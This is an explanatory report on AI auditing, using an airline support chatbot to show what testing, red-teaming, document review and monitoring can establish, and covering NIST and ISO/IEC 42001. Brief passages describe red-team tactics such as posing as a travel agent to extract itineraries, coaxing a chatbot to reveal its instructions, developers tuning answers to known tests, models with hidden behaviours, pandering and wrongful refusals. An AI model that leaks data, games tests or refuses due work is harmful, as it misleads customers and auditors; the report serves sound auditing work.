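# AI auditing: what an audit of a deployed system can establish, and why it is not a guarantee of reliability

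## What an AI audit is, and what a reliability claim says

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor then reports what they found. Hospitals, employers, banks and public agencies use AI systems whose workings outsiders cannot see, and an audit gives those outsiders some evidence for judging the systems.

AI auditing draws on two older practices. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against records that the company must hand over. In the 1960s, social scientists began running a different kind of audit, testing from the outside whether employers and lenders obeyed new civil rights laws. In the Penn Engineering interview *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa relates AI audits to those studies and gives an early case. American Airlines developed SABRE, a booking system for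 travel agents, in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias".

### The parts of an audit

An audit has an object, criteria, evidence, an auditor and a report. Most of these appear in the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) quality management definition, which the European Union's railway agency (ERA) reproduces in its glossary entry *Audit*. It defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far the object meets the criteria. Auditors must not be responsible for what they examine.

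The criteria need the most care. *The five elements*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, calls for criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, so that the auditor can measure the object against them with reasonable consistency. If the criterion were "The chatbot should be safe", two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. They could apply "The chatbot must state the refund terms in force on the day of the conversation" consistently, though it might not meet the other requirements.

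ICAEW also expects three parties to an engagement: the practitioner, the party responsible for the subject matter, and at least one other user of the report. That user may be the company's own board. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) lists the public, a regulator and a court among the possible recipients. Auditors who follow accounting practice largely agree on what the report should contain. The report described in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) includes what was in and out of scope, who was responsible for what, a statement on the auditor's independence, a summary of the work and the level of assurance.

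"Evaluation" is a looser term than "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. If a tester finds that a chatbot answers 94% of a set of questions correctly, that is an evaluation result, but not a pass or a fail. It becomes evidence in an audit once an auditor compares it with a criterion, say 95%, and reports that the chatbot missed it.

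Certification goes further than an audit report, and an audit can end without it. ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Accreditation is formal recognition, by another independent body, that a certifier works to international standards. Certifiers do not have to be accredited. In Britain the accrediting body is UKAS, the national accreditation service.

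A certificate is not a legal guarantee. ISO's vocabulary for this field, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, includes a note that such assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". A customer who loses money through a certified chatbot has no legal claim based on the certificate alone.

Researchers and governments define "audit" and "assurance" differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reserves "audit" for examining outcomes, mostly after release and in a somewhat punitive way. It uses "assurance" for constructive work that covers the development process as well as outcomes and continues throughout the system's life, but notes that other researchers call much the same work auditing. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats assurance as an industry in which auditing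 is one specialism. Metaxa describes AI audits as typically done from the outside, without the company's cooperation, which would exclude most of what accountants call auditing.

Here, "audit" means any systematic examination against stated criteria that ends in a report, whether the auditor looks at outputs or procedures, before or after release. "Assurance" means the justified confidence an audit gives people who rely on its report. An audit can provide a lot of assurance or very little, and Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of assurance.

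### Who does the auditing

A company can audit itself or hire someone to do it, and an outsider can audit it uninvited. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call these first-, second- and third-party audits.

First-party auditors are the company's own staff. They usually have good access to the system and are well placed to get faults fixed, but they seldom publish their findings. One exception reached the press in 2018, when Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Second-party auditors are contractors. The researchers Wilson and Mislove, for instance, examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and tested it on deliberately biased data. Third-party auditors have no contract with the company. ProPublica's journalists, for example, analysed Northpointe's software for predicting reoffending and showed that it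 wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

Sources differ on whether an independent auditor hired by the company counts as a third party. For ISO, a second party is someone with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer, and an independent certification body is a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on European AI audits, classes the "big four" consulting companies as second-party auditors because they work under contract. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call a hired independent auditor "external" and reserve "third-party" for auditors the company did not hire. The same hired certifier can therefore be a third party under ISO's definition and a second party under the definition used by Costanza-Chock and colleagues.

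This has led to disputes. When pymetrics marketed the Wilson and Mislove study as a "third-party audit", researchers objected in an open letter that the company had funded the study and that several of its employees had co-authored it.

In this report, an audit is first-party if the company conducts it itself, second-party if a contractor or business partner working for the company does, and third-party if an independent outsider does. An outsider paid by the company under audit (the auditee) does not clearly fit either the second-party or the third-party label, so it is better to state who pays the auditor than to rely on the label.

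### An airline's chatbot, and three things to audit

Imagine an airline whose support chatbot handles one million conversations a month. It has five parts:

- a language model, which the airline rents from an outside developer;
- instructions, a standing text that the airline's staff wrote and that goes to the model with every conversation, setting out its duties and limits;
- policy documents on fares, baggage and refunds, from which a search program retrieves the passages that seem relevant to a question;
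- filters, separate programs that screen customers' messages and the model's replies;
- a refund tool, through which the model can order a payment.

The airline also needs to decide what counts as a serious failure. In this example, the chatbot fails seriously if it gives false information about a fare, a refund or a travel requirement that a customer could act on at a loss, if it pays a refund that is not due or refuses one that is, or if it reveals one passenger's details to another. Clumsy wording does not count, and neither does handing a hard question to a human agent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would score a handover as a success if it was justified. Without that condition, a chatbot that handed every question to an agent would never fail seriously, even though it would be useless.

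Pan and colleagues cite a real example of false fare information, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which arose after the airline's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

An auditor could examine the model, the deployed system or the organisation. In a model audit, the auditor questions the developer's model on its own, and the results may be useful to thousands of companies that rent the same model. But to learn anything about this airline's refund rules, the auditor has to examine the deployed system, with all five parts running together.

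The difference shows up in failures that no single part causes. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure; the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The same kind of failure could happen at the airline. The search program finds last year's refund policy, the model summarises it accurately, the filters detect nothing offensive, and the customer books on terms that no longer apply. Each part could still pass its tests in isolation.

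Most measurement has nevertheless focused on the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a 2025 count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

An audit of the organisation instead examines who replaces the policy documents when the rules change, who may edit the instructions, and what happens to a complaint. Brundage and colleagues favour this wide view because they worry about "abstraction error", the mistake of judging the whole from a simplified or partial object. However, their proposal covers companies that develop the most capable models and leaves out those that, like the airline, only deploy what others have built. They add that an audit of a deploying company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. That condition is demanding for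 an airline, which cannot force its supplier to allow an audit.

### What a reliability claim says

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, without failure, over a stated amount of use under stated conditions. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Without a definition of failure, readers can't tell whether "99.9% reliable" refers to the accuracy of a chatbot's answers or only to its spelling.

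Average accuracy is a poor measure of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an accuracy score counts a harmless formatting error the same as a deleted file. A system that always fails on the same few tasks can also get the same score as one that fails at random. The airline could warn customers not to use the system for those few tasks, or send the tasks to staff, but it can do much less about random failures.

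The failure rate is the share of uses in which a defined kind of failure occurs. For the airline, it is the number of serious failures divided by the number of conversations. Forty complaints in a month would be a very bad result for a chatbot with 400 conversations, but could be a good one for a chatbot with a million, provided that most customers who were misled noticed and complained. Pan and colleagues warn that incident reports usually lack the denominator, which is needed to turn a count of failures into a rate.

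If a chatbot's failure rate is *p* and failures are independent, its reliability over *n* conversations, meaning the probability that none has a serious failure, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chatbot has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 conversations without a serious failure and about a 37% chance of completing 10,000, which is about seven hours of this airline's traffic. Over a full month the chance is practically zero. The formula is only a guide to scale, because real failures tend to cluster. For example, one outdated policy document can mislead hundreds of customers in an afternoon.

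The rate also depends on what customers ask. A claim about a failure rate is therefore incomplete without the operational profile, which is the mix of requests and conditions that a system meets in real use and how often each occurs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of conversations concern flight times and baggage, where the chatbot fails seriously once in 100,000, and 10% concern refunds, where it fails once in 1,000. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 1.1 in 10,000, which comes to 109 serious failures a month. If a strike grounds the fleet and refunds rise to 40% of conversations, the overall rate climbs to about 4 in 10,000, even though the software hasn't changed.

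After an audit, the airline might like to publish either "we found no serious fault" or "serious faults occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations". These are different claims, although they sound like a modest and a precise version of the same good news.

"We found no serious fault" is a statement about the auditors' search. It is true if they looked and found none, whether they read ten conversations or ten million. If a chatbot fails seriously once in 1,000 conversations, which is about a thousand times a month at this airline, there is still about a four in five chance that 200 randomly chosen test conversations will contain no serious fault.

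"Fewer than 1 in 10,000" describes the chatbot in use, including conversations that no auditor has seen and many that have not happened yet. The claim can be false even after a careful and honest audit. Auditors can also find a serious fault when the claim is true, because a determined tester may find in an afternoon a fault that customers hit once in a million conversations. Even if the claim is true, this airline's chatbot could have 99 serious failures every month. Engineers in older fields are used to stating targets this way. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

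A customer who reads that a chatbot "has passed an independent audit" probably hears something close to the numerical claim, or even a promise that it will not fail. The auditor may have established only that a search of a certain size found no failures. One explanation for this gap is that AI auditing is young. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) contrasts it with the auditing of financial, healthcare and software systems, where auditors have standard tools, measures and expertise. If youth is the cause, time, training and better access should close most of the gap. The other explanation is that any finite examination of a changing system has limits that even the best auditor would face.

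## How auditors work: testing, document review and monitoring

An auditor who wants to know whether the airline's chatbot works can test it, read the airline's documents and interview its staff, or study records of live conversations. Each method produces different evidence, so each supports a different statement in the audit report.

### Testing the chatbot

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, began a pilot in Singapore that matched 17 organisations using generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. One application was AskMax, the chatbot that answers travellers' questions at Changi Airport. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) breaks test design into four choices: which risks to test for, how to measure them, what inputs to give the application, and who or what grades the output. The foundation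 did not ask for the test results, so its report describes how the testers worked but not how well the applications performed. The scheme has continued as a "sandbox" since July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

The airline's auditor starts from the definition of a serious failure, which ready-made lists of risks cover only in part. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, Singapore's voluntary Starter Kit at first covered hallucination (a model's confident statement of something untrue), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. That list covers false fare information and leaked passenger details but not a refund that the chatbot wrongly refuses, so the auditor has to add that failure and decide how to measure it. For AskMax, false refusals were measured as the share of refused requests that were within the chatbot's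 remit and answerable from its documents.

The auditor next runs test conversations. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with agreed answers or scoring rules, used to compare systems. Firms in the pilot used benchmarks for general risks such as toxic content, but not to check answers drawn from a company's own documents. No public benchmark contains this airline's refund terms, so the auditor needs other questions. The auditor can sample real conversations from the logs, write new ones with the airline's staff, or have a language model generate questions from the policy documents, as one firm did for a road safety chatbot. Generated questions take little effort to write, but they share the gaps in the documents, so if the policy leaves out missed connections with a partner airline, the test probably will too.

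Old conversations are hard to reuse in testing because a customer's second message responds to the chatbot's first answer. If today's chatbot answers differently, the rest of the recording no longer fits. Testers therefore often have a second language model play the customer, as in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark with airline and retail tasks. The simulated customer receives instructions, such as to change a booking, and talks to an agent, an AI system that can look up and alter records. A program then checks whether the database has ended up in the one correct state and whether the agent's replies contained the required information. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that later reviews found faults in the benchmark's tasks and scoring.

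Test results also depend on the simulated customer. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), researchers kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's airline score varied by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *AURA* (2025), researchers read 50 simulated airline conversations and found that the simulated customer had departed from its instructions in 11.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, replaced the simulated customers with people on 18 retail tasks. The agent was GPT-4o, an old model, so the comparison is more informative than the scores. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. Some of the first gap may be chance, because the researchers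 sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each. Still, an auditor who relied on simulation alone could overestimate or underestimate the failure rate.

The auditor runs the conversations through the complete chatbot, with a dummy refund tool so that no money moves. Running each conversation several times is worthwhile because a language model can answer the same question differently. The auditor also records the version of every part, since the results apply only to the configuration tested.

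### Grading the answers

Fixed rules are enough when the right outcome is exact. For example, a program can compare the refund the chatbot paid with the amount due. Deciding whether an explanation of the baggage rules would mislead a customer takes judgement, and human reviewers are slow and expensive. Human reviewers and language models each graded results for 13 or 14 of the 17 Singapore applications, so at least ten applications had both. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), the case study of AskMax, lists aligning automated graders with human expectations among its main lessons.

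Model graders can be lenient. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) reports a test of a policy chatbot for students, with answers scored from 0 to 2. Human raters gave the answers an average of 1.24 for correctness and the model grader gave 1.44, with only slight agreement on individual answers. Their averages were almost the same for whether the answers stuck to the retrieved passages. That matters less to the airline, because an answer can stick to a retrieved policy that is out of date.

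*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found a larger problem when models graded feedback on students' computer programs. The graders recognised over 96% of valid outputs but under 25% of invalid ones. Suppose a grader with rates of 96% and 25% checked 10,000 airline conversations, ten of which contained serious failures. It would catch two or three of the ten and wrongly flag about 400 sound conversations. A grader given the current refund policy might do much better, but the auditor would have to measure that.

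*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a way to correct for such errors. Let *θ* be the true share of acceptable answers and *p* the share that the grader passes. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the grader passes an acceptable answer, and *q*₀ the probability that it fails an unacceptable one. The grader passes most of the good answers and some of the bad ones, so

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀), which gives *θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1).

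With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7, a chatbot whose answers are acceptable 90% of the time gets a pass rate of 84%, while one whose answers are acceptable half the time gets 60%. The pass rate is therefore too low for the good chatbot and too high for the poor one. Before applying the correction, the auditor needs a sample of answers labelled by people to estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀. If serious failures are rare, a random sample may contain too few of them to estimate *q*₀, and the auditor will need to add known failures.

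Human labels are also an imperfect reference. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when raters disagree, pooling their labels often makes model graders appear to match or surpass people. An auditor can guard against this by reporting how often the raters disagreed with each other.

The auditor might report that graders found three serious failures in 3,000 conversations sampled from March's traffic. The auditor can use this result to estimate the failure rate for that version of the chatbot and that mix of requests, with a margin of error that depends on the number of conversations sampled.

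### Provoking failures and comparing customers

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. In the Singapore pilot, the firm PRISM Eval used an automated tool to probe AskMax in six areas of content safety. Another firm, Vulcan, tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal confidential intellectual property and its own instructions. A red-teamer at the airline might pose as a travel agent and ask for a passenger's itinerary, or claim that a supervisor has already approved a refund.

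If the chatbot reveals the itinerary, the auditor has shown that it can leak passenger data and can list the steps that caused the leak. But 12 leaks in 300 attempts would not mean that 4% of customer conversations leak data, because the testers chose the attempts most likely to succeed. If all 300 attempts fail, the auditor can say only that these testers could not make the chatbot leak data with the time and skill they had.

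Auditors also test whether the chatbot serves some customers worse than others. They can send pairs of messages that differ only in a name or a dialect, or recruit people from different groups and give them the same tasks. Seshadri and colleagues used the second method and found that the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. Differences between the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not statistically significant.

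Simulated customers predicted the chatbot's results least accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An auditor who used only simulated customers could therefore overlook groups the chatbot serves badly. A comparison with real people supports conclusions only about the groups and tasks tested, and it doesn't explain why the results differ.

### What more access adds

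An auditor can run all these tests with black-box access, sending messages and reading the replies. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is too little. They distinguish three further kinds of access:

- grey-box access to some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words;
- white-box access to the full model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the ability to train it further;
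- outside-the-box access to information about how the company developed and deployed the system, such as source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Help from the company's technical staff counts here too.

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access, first because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, so they can miss failures that ordinary test sets don't trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also can't study the parts of the system separately. At the airline, they might see a harmless reply without knowing whether the model wrote it or a filter had replaced something worse. Queries can reveal failures, but Casper and colleagues add that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries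 can guarantee anything about a black-box system, including that it has no failures.

White-box access lets auditors search for failures more directly. They can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, whereas a black-box tester often has to try one change after another. They can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities resurface, and look for evidence in its internal state. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' political views. Questioning the chatbot would only give auditors examples of its behaviour. If they found that no classifier could predict a user's politics from the model's internal state, they would have stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way.

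Developers worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on site under confidentiality agreements. They conclude that auditors should always disclose what access they had, and that closer scrutiny requires more access. They consider white-box and outside-the-box access necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

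*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* rates black-box testing more highly, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since white-box access also lets auditors run black-box tests. The practical question is how much auditors gain from the extra access.

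Experiments since then have had mixed results. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method of testing for bias by manipulating a model's internal state. The method often revealed substantial bias where a black-box test showed little. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and gave AI agents various tools to uncover the behaviours. Black-box tools performed best overall, provided that supporting software structured how the agents used them. White-box tools helped on some models, but their raw output was too long and noisy for the agents to use directly. An auditor with access to a model's weights therefore also needs good tools for examining them.

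Time and information matter as well. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats model access, information about the model and time as separate things that a developer can grant to outside evaluators of the most capable models. It defines three levels of access, from AL1 (black-box access with minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access with comprehensive information). These evaluators often get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues add that such access still depends on the developer's discretion.

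For the airline, outside-the-box access is probably the most useful. The airline can show an auditor its instructions, policy documents, filters and logs, but it rents its model and cannot hand over the weights. A dated list of the documents that the search program can retrieve might reveal an outdated refund policy in minutes, and the weights would not help much with that problem.

### Reviewing documents and interviewing staff

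Reviewing documents and interviewing staff lets an auditor examine how a company built its system and how it runs it. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out an early procedure. Outside auditors at the time tended to arrive after a system had already harmed its users, and could see only its outputs. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed that a company's own auditors work through five stages before launch:

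1. Scoping. The auditors review the intended use and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
2. Mapping. They identify who worked on the system, interview them, and begin to list the ways it could fail and the effects of each failure.
3. Artifact collection. They check that the developers have produced the expected documents, including descriptions of the training data and of the model's performance and limits.
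4. Testing. They test for the failures they ranked highest and rate each risk by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's stated principles, draw up a repair plan with the engineers and write a summary report.

Raji and colleagues illustrated this with two invented clients, one wanting a smile detector for photo booths and the other a tool to screen for child abuse. The researchers acknowledged that internal auditors share the interests of the company they examine.

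Kim and colleagues designed their procedure for outsiders. The auditor first finds the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. A responsibility matrix shows how involved each role should be at each stage of the system's life, from deciding what it is for to monitoring it in use. An interview protocol lists questions for each role. At the airline, the auditor might ask the team that runs the chatbot who removes old refund policies, then ask the staff who handle complaints whether old policies still turn up. The auditor also collects data, code, models and documentation.

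The auditor then scores the system with a maturity matrix, a table that describes four levels of practice for each topic: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. The auditor scores process and outcome separately. For example, on how well the system fits the organisation's existing work, the process is lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome is lagging if the old way is better in every relevant respect. Finally, the auditor uses a report template to turn the scores into one of four overall grades, with recommendations for reaching the next level. One grade means that the auditor did not get enough access to judge.

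Kim and colleagues tried this on two systems, each at an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. At a private firm, they interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already withdrawn. They learned that business leaders had pushed for the project to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. A designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. One of its users wanted to know how the tool affected people who needed housing, but had no way to find out.

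They also presented the procedure to six experts for ten minutes each and asked for their views. Most found it comprehensive and thought that experienced auditors could learn it easily. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. Three suggested changes for companies that, like the airline, use someone else's model. These suggestions included adding a role for "integrators" and skipping some stages.

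The two trials show that the interviews can reveal real problems, but they are weak evidence that the procedure improves AI systems. The researchers applied their own method, and they tested the matrix on the tagging tool after using interviews about that same tool to help write it. They collected no training data, performance figures or documentation from either organisation, so they had little besides interviews to judge outcomes by. They did not compare their procedure with another method or check whether the organisations acted on the findings. The experts came through professional contacts and were judging a presentation. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that properly testing effectiveness would require a randomised study that followed organisations over time.

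The airline's auditor can state, from documents and interviews, that a procedure for replacing refund policies exists, that a named person is responsible for it, and that dated records show the person following it. This does not establish that the chatbot gives correct answers. Kim and colleagues assume that good design and governance lead to better behaviour, but do not claim to have shown it.

### Monitoring live conversations

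Monitoring means recording how a system behaves in use and responding to what the records show. Each log entry should include the customer's messages, the chatbot's replies, the passages the search program retrieved, any actions by the filters or refund tool, and the version of each component. If the airline stores only the replies, an auditor who finds a wrong refund term can't tell whether the document was out of date or the model misstated it. AI Verify Foundation likewise recommends checking intermediate steps as well as final outputs.

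Reviewers can then read a sample of conversations. The sample has to be random if the airline wants to estimate a failure rate, because conversations that customers complained about or a filter flagged are not typical. But a small random sample, like a small test, will probably miss rare failures. Where the right answer is on file, a program can check every case, for example by comparing each refund the chatbot pays with the booking and the fare rules.

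Any of the month's million conversations can lead to a complaint, but only if the customer notices that something went wrong. A passenger who gets wrong visa information from the chatbot will find out at the airport, but one who is wrongly refused a refund may believe the chatbot and never complain. For each complaint, the incident record should link to the conversation and include the cause, the fix and the number of other customers affected.

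Alerts warn staff when a measurement crosses a set limit, for example when refunds per hour double. They can limit the damage but rarely prevent it altogether. If someone loads an outdated policy at nine and an alert goes off at ten, the system will have handled about 1,400 conversations in between, some of them about refunds. A fluent wrong answer may trigger no alert, because nothing measurable has changed.

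Monitoring finds failures after they have reached customers, but it covers the requests customers actually make, including those no tester thought of. If staff confirm 40 serious failures from March, the auditor can report that at least 40 occurred that month, though the true number could be much higher.

| Method | Evidence | Claim it supports | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on sampled or simulated conversations | Graded answers from a known version | An estimated failure rate for that version and mix of requests | Requests missing from the test; grading errors |
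| Red-teaming | Records of attempts to provoke failure | A particular failure is possible | How often customers meet it; attacks that nobody tried |
| Group comparisons | Results for different groups on the same tasks | These groups got different results on these tasks | Other groups and tasks; the cause of the difference |
| Documents and interviews | Records and staff accounts | A procedure exists and staff followed it | Whether the chatbot's answers are correct |
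| Monitoring | Logs, reviewed samples, complaints and alerts | At least this many failures occurred in a stated period | Failures that nobody noticed or measured |

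## Who audited AI in 2024, and against which standards

In 2024, AI auditors worked in many kinds of organisation, and most of them chose their own criteria. Large technology companies had internal teams. In 2022, Costanza-Chock and colleagues had listed such teams at Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Snap and Twitter. Companies could also hire outside auditors, such as the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) or the non-profit ForHumanity. Academics, civil society groups and journalists at outlets such as ProPublica and the Markup audited systems uninvited. Specialist evaluators such as Apollo Research and government bodies such as Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested the most capable models.

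The large accounting firms were just starting in AI auditing. Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* reported in February 2024 that Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC all saw a business opportunity. KPMG was developing services that would attest whether data sets were accurate and followed certain standards. EY's global chief technology officer, Nicola Morini Bianzino, was more doubtful. Morini Bianzino said an AI audit might look more like a bank's risk management than "a certifying mark", and added, "I don't know technically how we would do that." This was one executive's opinion, but it carries some weight because EY stood to earn money from selling such a mark.

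Research on auditing has grown since then, but much of it remains at the design stage. Davis and colleagues reviewed audits of complete AI systems in August 2026 and found that over 66% were concepts or proposals and that most lacked an independent outside auditor. They counted published research, so their figures don't measure the number of commercial audits.

### What auditors reported about their own work

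*Who Audits the Auditors?*, published in 2022, gives the fullest picture of the field before 2024. The researchers listed 438 people at 189 organisations who audited AI or did closely related work. They interviewed ten leading figures, then sent a survey to contacts at all 189 organisations. Of the 152 people who replied, only 56 had taken part in an audit. Most respondents lived in the United States, and the auditors had worked on systems for various uses, including hiring, credit, insurance, social media and local government. The survey predates ChatGPT, so few of the audits can have involved chatbots like the airline's.

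About 77% of the auditors said they assessed accuracy, fairness and statistical soundness, and just as many assessed training data quality. Only about half looked at how the company had built the system or whether people could report harm. Fewer than 40% checked how well a system withstood deliberate attack. Many of these auditors might have measured the accuracy of the airline's chatbot without asking who updates the refund policies it uses.

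Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. An internal audit lead at a social media company said there are "literally no standards".

Outsiders could rarely check the work. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied documentation and four supplied results. Several cited confidentiality agreements with clients. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, said that clients would not hire her if she demanded disclosure. Yet 82% of respondents wanted the law to require at least some disclosure. The auditors they named as best in the field tended to publish their methods and results, perhaps partly because respondents could only judge audits they had been able to read.

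Auditors said the main barriers were companies' reluctance to be audited and the high cost of audits. Several interviewees blamed lawyers for the reluctance. A company that finds discrimination has to act on it, but it can claim ignorance if it never looks. In addition, 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, while no internal auditors did. About 42% of all auditors lacked access to reports of harm after release, which at the airline would include customers' complaints.

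Auditors also had little power after finishing an audit. About 65% could not get the company to commit to fixing problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that the company did not make. Because at most 46 auditors answered these questions, and only about a dozen of each type, the figures are better evidence that these barriers existed than of how common they were.

Of the respondents, 95% said the law should require audits for at least high-stakes systems. New York City had already passed such a law for hiring software. Respondents split almost evenly over whether regulation should define what an audit includes (47%) or only provide standards and guidelines (53%). O'Neil worried that a legal definition would be too narrow. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, feared that without one, disingenuous businesses would rush to sell "audits". Accrediting auditors was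 among the respondents' lowest priorities.

### The NIST framework

An auditor who wanted published criteria in 2024 could start with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released in January 2023. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies, assign responsibilities and train staff, including for risks that come from other companies' software and data.
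- Map: establish what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- Measure: test the system before release and regularly afterwards, using documented methods.
- Manage: respond to the risks and keep monitoring them.

Much of the Measure function would suit the airline. Its staff should show how the chatbot performs in conditions similar to real use, monitor it after launch and document any risks they cannot measure. People who did not develop the chatbot should take part in regular assessments.

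An auditor could check whether the airline does all this, but could not conclude from it that the chatbot is reliable enough, because NIST sets no pass mark. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its goals. NIST leaves the organisation to define this where no law or industry guideline does. NIST also acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that laboratory results may differ from those in real use.

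Organisations may also select the parts of the framework that suit them, rather than treat it as a checklist. Two airlines could both truthfully say they use it, even if one had adopted every part and the other only a few.

NIST published a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page now states that NIST is revising the framework. In July 2026, NIST also launched a programme to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Those grades may help the airline choose a model, but they will not cover the airline's refund documents.

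### ISO/IEC 42001 and what its certificate covers

The other general document was ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. A company can be certified as meeting it, which is not possible with the NIST framework. The certificate covers the company's "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which it manages its AI.

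In the standard, ISO (2023) requires a company to:

1. decide what its management system covers;
2. adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities;
3. set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones;
4. assess its risks, including their consequences and, where applicable, their likelihood, and compare them with those criteria;
5. choose controls (measures that reduce or contain risk), compare them with a reference list and justify in writing what it includes and leaves out;
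6. get managers to approve the plan and accept the risks that remain;
7. assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society;
8. monitor the results, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

The company sets the limit on acceptable risk. Suppose two airlines each handle a million conversations a month. One accepts serious failures in up to 1 in 500 conversations, or 2,000 a month, and the other accepts up to 1 in 50,000, or 20 a month. Both can earn the same certificate if they measure their failures, act when they exceed their limits and keep the required records. A certifier might object that the first airline had failed to take its legal duties to passengers into account, as it must, but the standard sets no maximum failure rate for the certifier to enforce.

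Companies that sell the certificates describe the standard similarly. TÜV NORD's *ISO 42001 requirements explained* describes it as a standard for management and governance rather than a technical standard for the design of an individual AI system.

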